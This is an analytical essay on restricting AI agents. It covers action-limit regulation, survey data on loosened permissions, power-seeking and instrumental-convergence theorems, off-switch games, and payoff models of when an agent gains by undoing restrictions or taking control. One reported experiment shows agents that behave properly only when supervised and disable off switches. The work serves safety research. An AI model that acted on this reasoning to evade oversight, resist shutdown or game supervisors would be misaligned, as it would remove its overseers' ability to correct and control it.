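A common rule needs something regulators can measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that this threshold is a poor guide for agents, because they get much of their ability from computation after training. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in.

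Osogami suggests that developers give a regulator three things:

- a description of the actions the agent may take on its own
- the longest sequence of actions it may take without human intervention
- evidence that shorter sequences have been safe

In its simplest form, the rule permits sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Regulators could count only actions that affect something outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and ignore its internal reasoning. A tool AI would then have a limit of zero, which regulators could raise gradually as evidence came in.

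The weak point is the step from T − 1 to T. An agent with ten possible actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and a million of six, so nobody can test them all. Some plans are also harmless until their last step, such as one that ends by transferring money. Osogami presents the rule as a starting point and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. He has no solution for agents that each stay within their own limit but cooperate by chance.

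The rule also depends on what happens when an agent reaches its limit. An agent limited to ten actions could still take 1,000 if someone approved the next ten about a hundred times, perhaps without reading them. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions, with the limit built into their objective. The limit would then be a penalty, not a restriction, unless separate software also stopped the agent.

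### What organisations allowed by late 2026

Karnofsky was partly right. The first widely used general-purpose language models mostly answered questions, which suggests that broad ability doesn't require much freedom to act. But developers then connected the same kind of model to tools, as Gwern's economic argument would predict. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google among the companies promoting agents in 2025, and attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm.

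In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live production system with nobody checking its work.

Oversight has lagged behind deployment. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three quarters had encountered at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter of organisations reported AI connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported it accessing data it shouldn't have seen and taking unapproved actions.

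The survey relies on self-reports and counts organisations rather than actions, so an organisation that dropped one minor approval may count the same as one that dropped hundreds. It is still good evidence that many principals are loosening their limits, but it doesn't show that competition is the reason.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, gave Zorz another explanation. He said it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. So organisations plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells security controls, so he has an interest in saying this, but the survey partly supports him. Most respondents considered limits on AI's access more important than foreseeing every threat, yet only a quarter named defining what an agent may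 do as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular answer.

If Nandakumara is right, many organisations would benefit from tighter limits even if none of their competitors adopted them, so they wouldn't need a treaty or a common rule. A vendor could help by selling agents that start with few permissions, so that customers have to decide which ones to add.

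## The case that a restricted agent will try to regain its options

An agent with few permissions may have a reason to get more. For example, the email assistant whose goal is an empty inbox would gain 5 points by regaining the ability to delete emails. Calculating that gain requires knowing the assistant's goal, but some AI safety researchers argue that almost any goal would give a restricted agent a similar reason, because options are useful for almost everything.

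Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their goals from modification, and described further drives to avoid harm and acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, describes these drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Its example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Even this harmless-sounding goal gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

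Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that some means are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people have a reason to file a tax return whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive.

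Even a modest goal can call for a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if doing so has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

This argument implies that if a permission is useful for most goals, an agent without it probably has a reason to get it back, even if nobody knows the agent's goal. Bostrom adds that we can use this reasoning to predict what a very capable agent will aim for, but not how it will pursue it. A principal may therefore block every method she can think of and still miss the one the agent uses.

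### An example with three outcomes

Suppose an agent could bring about outcome A, B or C, and a restriction leaves it only A and B. It can accept the restriction or undo it, and it loses nothing by undoing it. Nobody knows its goal, so each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it tosses a coin when it has no preference.

| Agent's favourite | Probability | Gains from undoing the restriction? | Chance that it does so |
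| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/3 | No | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | No | 1/2 |
| C | 1/3 | Yes | 1 |

The agent undoes the restriction two thirds of the time, but in half of those cases it is indifferent and chooses at random. If undoing the restriction had even a tiny downside, only the third of agents whose favourite is C would do it.

The number of agents that would accept a larger loss to undo the restriction depends on how strongly they prefer C. If each agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, those that like C best gain 0.25 on average by undoing the restriction. About 24% of all agents would give up 0.1 to undo it, and only 4% would give up 0.5.

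Tighter restrictions give more agents a reason to undo them. If a restriction leaves m of N outcomes, it removes the agent's favourite with probability 1 − m/N. An agent that keeps 95 of 100 outcomes has a 5% chance of losing its favourite, while one that keeps two has a 98% chance. So the convergence argument is much stronger against boxing than against removing one rarely useful tool.

### Turner's theorem

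*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result about agents that act over many steps. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states and receives a numerical reward in each one. The reward function, which sets these rewards, represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards.

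They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula averages over many possible reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

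Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. An agent with three states to pick from has a power of 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If most of them gave a high reward for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by using symmetry. For example, suppose an agent can either allow a shutdown or stay on and settle in state X or state Y. Three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown, X and Y in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four.

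Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of X produces a reward function that favours staying on. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, those that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour staying on, whatever numbers the function contains.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If every option the agent would have after the second action has a counterpart among its options after the first, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. Turner and colleagues conclude that keeping options open tends to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies at once can reach only a "game over" state, while one that stays alive can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, few of which resemble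 the game's real scoring.

The tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to choose a room with many exits or a room with few.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many other decision procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake. Turner takes his theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", but they support "very probably" only if real goals are spread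 roughly evenly across the rearrangements.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

The theorem also assumes that a goal is a sum of rewards collected over time. Tarsney (2025) drops this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more.

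Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, and its goal is random in a weak sense. All outcomes are equally likely to be valuable to it, every possible goal has a nonzero probability in advance, and it is never indifferent between all outcomes. When two choices are equally good, it picks one at random.

His Proposition 1 shows that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. The proof has three steps:

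1. Take a lottery that only the larger set contains. A standard theorem in geometry guarantees that some goal makes this lottery better than everything in the smaller set.
2. Slightly different goals have the same effect, so there is a positive probability that the agent has one of them. If it does, it chooses the larger set.
3. With any other goal, the best lottery in the smaller set is just as good as the best in the larger one, since the larger set contains it too. The agent then chooses at random.

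In the three-outcome example, the extra lottery is C for certain, and the goals in step 2 are those that rank C first.

Proposition 2 shows that the agent will almost surely choose the more powerful position if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose a restricted agent can aim for any of three outcomes, but gets the one it aims for 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Without the restriction, the figures are 80% and 10%. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 averages 0.7 with the restriction and 0.85 without it.

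An agent with any other goal has a similar reason to undo the restriction. For the best lottery available under the restriction, the larger set contains another that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers this second lottery unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes, so it would accept at least a small loss to undo the restriction.

The two propositions suggest a difference between kinds of restriction. Removing one tool is often like removing outcome C, because it matters only to agents whose goals need that tool. Limiting an agent's money, computing power or running time is closer to the second case, because it can make the agent worse at nearly everything. Tarsney warns that treating resources as useful for every goal involves "quite a bit of idealization", but more goals probably conflict with a limit on resources than with the loss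 of a single tool.

He applies the same reasoning to survival and information. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, so survival doesn't remove any lottery from its options. Free information doesn't remove any either, because the agent can ignore it.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals will choose.

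With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the other three with 1/6. The table gives the expected value of each position for two kinds of agent.

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
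| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly needs to avoid the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please needs to promote the good one. Most agents will therefore choose the first position if most are easy to please, and the second if most are hard to please. Someone who knows nothing about the agents' goals can't say which position they would treat as more powerful.

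A path with more options may not attract more agents either. In another of Tarsney's examples, one path leads to a single lottery and the other lets the agent choose between two. The single lottery gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. Both lotteries on the other path make outcome 2 more likely and outcome 1 less likely, while the probability of outcome 3 stays the same. An agent therefore takes the path with two lotteries only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is true half the time.

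### How weak the tendency may be

An agent may benefit from having something without having good reason to pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to make it because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

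Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's goals.

He also allows an agent to care about how it reaches an outcome, so it might value getting A under a restriction differently from getting A after undoing the restriction. The three-outcome example then has five outcomes, two with the restriction and three without. If the agent's values for all five are independent and follow the same distribution, it undoes the restriction 60% of the time instead of 67%. In the other 40% of cases, it would give something up to keep the restriction, which no agent would do in the original example.

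This version doesn't make agents safer in every respect, because the share that would give up at least a little to undo the restriction rises from a third to 60%. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an agent that values A highly will probably value it about as much with the restriction as without it, which brings back the original example.

When an agent makes a single choice with no further decisions to follow, Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. He finds three biases that can arise in other situations:

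- toward choices that leave less to chance
- toward keeping its present desires
- toward choices that allow more choices later

Regaining lost options fits the last of these biases, but it may also make the future less predictable, and the bias against chance would then count against it. In an online discussion of the draft, Gallow told a reader that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a particular decision.

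A bias toward more choices can endanger an agent. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game by taking a safe option or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same decision again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires that commits to a plan at the start will probably play. Gallow uses the example to show that a preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival. But an agent that would risk destruction to get more choices might also risk it to escape a restriction, so the example should not reassure a principal.

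His other main point is that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to break its restriction than to do any other particular thing, but still be unlikely to break it.

The size of the bias varies greatly with the decision, and it can be large. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a series of prizes and can take the current one or wait for the next. With five prizes, all known in advance, it passes up the first in four cases out of five. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human control is a disadvantage for an agent with almost any goal, accepts that the size of these biases is an open question.

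### From useful to pursued

Gallow's distinction between what is valuable and what is rational to pursue also appears in the work of the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
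- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe need to show Catastrophic Goal Pursuit but usually offer evidence for Goal Realization. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries.

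A restriction can fail without causing a catastrophe. If a refund assistant raises its own refund cap, its owner loses money whether or not the assistant has wider goals. She would therefore have reason to worry even if only Goal Pursuit were true. But the bank example also counts against Goal Pursuit, since an assistant might have a use for a higher cap and still leave the cap alone because it also values following its owner's rules.

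Thorstad has a separate objection to Turner's theorem. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state it might count a different set of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most rearrangements of any reward function. A principal could then keep an agent contained by giving it enough trivial options. If this seems absurd because the agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, then the number of available states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

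This is a good objection to any estimate based on counting outcomes. The 98% figure above would change if someone split one outcome into many near-copies. The objection has less force against Tarsney's Propositions 1 and 2, because they compare a set of lotteries with a smaller set inside it. However the outcomes are counted, an agent that can leave and return has at least as many possibilities as one that must stay.

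Thorstad also doubts that rearranging goals reveals much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. An AI's training similarly favours some goals over others.

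This seems right, but a goal learned in training doesn't have to be random to conflict with a restriction. Rewarding an email assistant for clearing messages quickly, for example, could easily teach it to value deleting them. Turner and colleagues warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad is more optimistic about language models, because they understand moral reasons and the intentions behind a request. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and explained why. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what it would do over a long task with real tools. Experiments on agents that face real limits test this more directly.

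### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney accepts that his results may predict little when an agent's options are hard to rank. But he argues that they predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power. He defines this as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could serve the agent better, whatever its goal.

The two agents in the four-outcome example no longer disagree if absolute power is available. The agent that is easy to please gets 1 from it, the same as from ruling out the bad outcome. The agent that is hard to please also gets 1, up from 1/2 under its best alternative. No other position would give either agent more, and an agent with very limited influence might give up a lot or take large risks to reach such a position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes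 their expected value only slightly.

This addresses part of Gallow's case by identifying a situation in which the details of an agent's goal matter less. It doesn't address Thorstad's point that an agent might also care about what it does to others. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent could be averse to seeking power, so its behaviour isn't certain. He suggests that someone who knew nothing about its goals should consider an attraction to power equally likely, so the overall tendency would remain. That reply depends on ignorance of the agent's goals, so it wouldn't apply to a developer who had trained the agent to respect its limits and had evidence that the training worked.

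Tarsney also thinks the tendency may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and no agent can expect complete control. Most companies that deploy agents today do so in such a world. An email assistant that regained a deletion tool would still be nowhere near absolute power, so its owner learns more from what its training rewarded than from the theorems. The theorems matter more for a system that could overpower everyone who might restrict it again. Tarsney adds that, for the first superintelligent agent, even a 50% chance of power-seeking would be more than enough reason to worry.

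### An agent whose options nobody reacts to

The theorems all take the rest of the world's responses as given. In Turner and colleagues' model, an action has the same effects whatever else the agent could have done. Tarsney's decision trees likewise fix the probability of every chance event. He illustrates the consequence with a group of friends ordering pizza. Each would accept any toppings that someone else suggested, so by his definition each has absolute power over the order.

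People who deploy AI agents may decide what to allow based on what an agent is able to do. In the deployment game, the principal won't deploy an AI that can betray her, so an AI that keeps the option to betray can reach only one outcome, no deployment. An AI that visibly gives up that option can either do the job or refuse to work, which leaves both sides as they would have been without deployment. By Tarsney's definition, this AI has gained power by accepting a restriction, because it can reach more outcomes even though it has fewer actions.

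So the theorems don't conflict with the case for visible self-binding. They concern the outcomes an agent can reach, and when other people react, an agent with more actions may reach fewer outcomes. Bostrom recognised that an agent could miss good deals if potential partners didn't trust it, and suggested that it might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments and let others verify that it had done so. He also wrote that powerful rivals could qualify his examples in ways nobody yet fully understood.

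Before the principal decides whether to deploy the AI, it can gain by giving up the option to betray her. After she has deployed it, regaining that option would add an outcome without removing any, provided that she wouldn't notice or couldn't respond. The AI is then in the same position as the agent choosing between two outcomes and three. So an AI that had good reason to accept a restriction can later have a reason to undo it, unless it might lose more by trying than the lost options are worth.

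## Whether a restriction can leave the agent no reason to undo it

An agent that would like its lost options back still has to decide whether trying to regain them is worth the risk. Suppose it gets R by staying within the restriction, F if it regains its options, and L if it tries and fails, all measured by its own goal. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c either way, trying pays only if

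pF + (1 − p)L − c > R.

The chance of success, p, has to exceed (R + c − L)/(F − L). If F is 10 and L and c are zero, this threshold is R/10.

| Value of staying within the restriction | An attempt pays if its chance of success is above |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | 90% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 2 | 20% |

The email assistant whose goal is an empty inbox gets 5 if it can't delete emails, 10 if it can, and 0 if its owner stops using it. If a failed attempt to regain deletion access would make the owner stop using it, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%.

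A principal who distrusts her agent may want to tighten its limits, but that lowers both what the agent gets within them (R) and its chance of undoing them (p). Say the agent gets 6 within its limits, 10 if it undoes them, and 0 if it tries and fails. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 5 on average, so the agent doesn't try. If she then tightens the limits and cuts R to 2 and p to 30%, an attempt is worth 3, so the agent tries. Her risk of losing control has gone from zero to 30%. The tighter limits would have deterred the agent only if they had cut p to 20% or less.

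Punishing failed attempts lowers L. If L is −10 instead of 0, an agent that gets 6 within its limits needs an 80% chance of success to break even on an attempt, instead of 60%. But punishment can't deter an agent that already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's is in this position. The law treats it as property, so it can expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it whatever it does. R is then no higher than L, and if making an attempt doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

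If R + c is at least F, the agent has no reason to try to undo the restriction, even if it is certain to succeed. Training the agent to dislike breaking its limits is one way to raise c. With an R of 6, a dislike worth 4 is enough. *The Veto Variable* credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with the argument that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable. It is hard to check from outside whether training has produced such a dislike and how strong it is.

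### Repeating the deployment game

In the one-shot deployment game, an AI that could betray its principal would do so, so she never deployed it. Suppose they interact repeatedly. She has restricted the AI so that it can't betray her unless it undoes the restriction, and if it does, she will never use it again. The AI can earn 1 per round for as long as she trusts it, or it can undo the restriction and betray her, which earns it 3 once and nothing afterward.

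How it chooses depends on its discount factor δ: a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to it as the same payoff now. Doing the job forever is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ),

which is at least 3 if δ is at least two thirds. An AI that patient stays within its limits even if it is sure that it could break them. Her threat is credible because, once she expects betrayal, refusing to deploy the AI is also best for her.

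*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a more general version for two agents who have agreed to a contract. If they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both keep to it. The proof assumes that both learn after every round whether either has broken the contract, and that each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating.

The first assumption matters a lot. If the principal notices only a share q of betrayals, the AI can betray her repeatedly until she catches it, and the δ needed to prevent this rises to 2/(2 + q). That is 0.8 if she notices half of them and 0.95 if she notices one in ten.

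The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. A factor of two thirds then means the AI expects three rounds on average. But if it knows which round will be the last, cooperation fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one. Gradual disarmament fails the same way when the players know which cut will be the last. A principal who plans to retire an agent therefore can't rely on the prospect of future work to keep it within its limits.

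In theory, lengthening a repeated interaction should never make cooperation harder to sustain. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested language models in a repeated trust game whose average length ranged from 3.3 to 20 rounds. Most models earned the most per round, and cooperated at close to their highest rate, when games averaged about 13 rounds. Lengthening games beyond that helped some models and hurt others. A principal should therefore be cautious about predicting a particular model's behavior from its payoffs alone.

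### When one success is enough

The two-thirds threshold assumes that the AI gets nothing after the principal stops using it. Suppose it could earn x per round without her. It then stays within its limits only if

δ ≥ 2/(3 − x).

If x is 0.5, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.8. If x is 1, the AI earns as much alone as it does working for her, and no δ below 1 is high enough.

If the AI could earn more than 1 per round alone, patience makes the problem worse. At 2 per round, betrayal would gain it 3 when δ is 0.5 and 11 when δ is 0.9. Patience makes an agent safer when its future income depends on the principal, but more dangerous when one successful betrayal would let it do without her.

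Saklakov (2026) studies an AI of this second sort in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI receives a reward of 1 per step, but people may shut it down at any step. It can also take control from them, which ends the risk of shutdown, but it then loses the current step's reward and suffers a further loss from the conflict. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50, and taking control is worth 99 minus the loss from the conflict. So the AI gains by taking control unless it would lose more than about 49 in the conflict.

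Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which may make the result look worse than it is. If failure left the AI with nothing, it would need a 51% chance of success to prefer taking control, even if conflict carried no penalty. For an impatient AI with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 9.17 and taking control is worth at most 9, so it would cooperate even if an attempt were certain to succeed.

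He also proves that there can be no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, because they would foresee this and shut it down first. If people become more likely to shut the AI down, it gains less from cooperating and more from taking control, which can make people even more likely to shut it down.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise argues that we shouldn't expect an AI to try to disempower people when it can expect to lose more than it would gain. Most of today's agents surely would lose more, since an email assistant, for example, has no way to support itself without an owner. If an agent could do more alone, its principal would have to rely more on making such an attempt unlikely to succeed.

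### An agent that is unsure what its principal wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which isn't sure what that is. The agent then benefits from the person being able to stop it, because it learns something about its own goal from her decision.

In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0 to both.

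Suppose an email assistant of this kind has drafted a reply to an important customer. It estimates a 70% chance that sending the reply would bring its owner 4 points of benefit and a 30% chance that it would do 6 points of harm. Sending it at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. If the assistant waits for the owner's decision and she always decides correctly, she allows the reply only when it is beneficial, and the average is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. Waiting therefore gains 1.8 points, which is the expected harm it avoids.

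Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human to either allow its proposed action or switch the robot off. It does strictly better by waiting if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

This result depends on the robot sharing the human's goal. An assistant whose only goal is an empty inbox learns nothing useful from its owner's objections. The result also depends on how sure the robot is that its action is good and how well the human decides. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so the assistant should wait only if she errs less than 39% of the time. If it were 99% sure that the reply was good, it should wait only if she erred less than 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell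 and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

A developer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no idea what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but eventually less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Restricting its action space might therefore reduce how much usefulness it loses when a developer makes it uncertain enough to defer.

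Even a rational human can be a poor judge if she doesn't know what the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Suppose that running the code has these values:

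| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −2 | 6 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user refuses when she has version 1.0, because the code does harm there on average, and agrees when she has version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking and asking only about code for version 2.0. But if it could tell her which code it had, she would agree only when the versions matched, and the average would be 2.25. So the assistant has a reason to bypass a rational user only because they can't share what they know, and a principal can weaken that reason by making it easy for her agent to explain its proposals.

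The main objection to relying on this kind of deference is that the developer must give the agent the right beliefs about people. *The Veto Variable* cites an argument by Carey that an agent with a wrong initial view of the human's rationality or values can resist correction. Suppose the assistant in the first example wrongly believes its owner errs half the time. It values waiting at 0.5 and sending at 1, so it sends the reply without asking, even if she never errs. An off switch is most valuable when the developer has made a mistake, but this mistake gives the agent a reason to bypass the switch.

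The agent's uncertainty may not last either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about its goal in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An assistant that has read thousands of its owner's emails may also become so sure of her wishes that it sees little point in asking her. The off-switch game gives a good reason to make agents uncertain about their goals, but that uncertainty doesn't replace a restriction that works whatever the agent believes.

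### Agents that learn while someone overrides them

An agent may also have no reason to resist a restriction if its training doesn't take the restriction into account. Langlois and Everitt study this possibility in what they call a modified-action Markov decision process, where the agent picks an action but a supervisor or software may replace it before it takes effect.

Many agents that learn from reward estimate a value for each action, made up of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the situation that follows. Training methods differ in how they value that next situation:

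- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, even if a supervisor would override it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the action that the agent's own policy would pick next, and also ignores overrides.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually happens next, including any override.
- **Evolution strategies** don't value individual actions. They try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward.

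Suppose that in one situation the best action is worth 10, but a supervisor almost always replaces it with one worth 2. Q-learning values the situation at 10, so the agent seeks it out and usually gets 2. Empirical Sarsa values it at only slightly more than 2, so the agent prefers a situation worth 6 in which nobody overrides it.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. These methods therefore give an agent no incentive to avoid being overridden. Empirical Sarsa can teach an agent to avoid situations where overrides are likely, but it can't teach the agent to change its current action to prevent one. Evolution strategies can teach it to do both.

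All four methods were tested on a task that an agent could do either in a simulation or for real. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned one extra point in either version. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor checked what the agent would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor cancelled the task and the agent lost 3 points. One time in ten, the agent got the version it hadn't chosen.

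| Training method | What the agent learned to do | Average reward implied by the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task and exploit the flaw in both versions | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw in both versions | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose the real task, behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw for real | 2.7 |

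Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. An agent that always did the task properly would have earned an average reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones to have, because their failures show the supervisor that the scoring is flawed.

An agent that ignores overrides may also ignore its own impairment, which it treats as another override. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank the whisky. The other two methods produced agents that avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get good behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment, but must know in advance which changes the agent should notice.

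The proofs also require the agent to take every action often enough to learn its value. If a restriction removes an action completely, the agent never finds out what reward it would have received, so the theorems don't establish what the agent will learn.

The reassuring results probably don't extend to language-model agents. Developers often train these agents by reinforcing whole sequences of actions that scored well, which is closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning in this respect. The agents can also read about their limits and reason about them. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model, notes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how others may override it.

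### Making the permitted options better

A principal can also weaken an agent's motive to undo a restriction by raising R, the value to the agent of staying within its limits. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose doing this for very capable AI systems by giving them legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue.

They model people and AIs as playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, so the principal's power over the AI is part of what drives the conflict in this model.

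One remedy would be a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right, an AI would get a payoff of 1,500 for obeying people who exploit its work, and the people would get 3,500. The AI would then do better obeying than fighting, which would get it 1,000. But this result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

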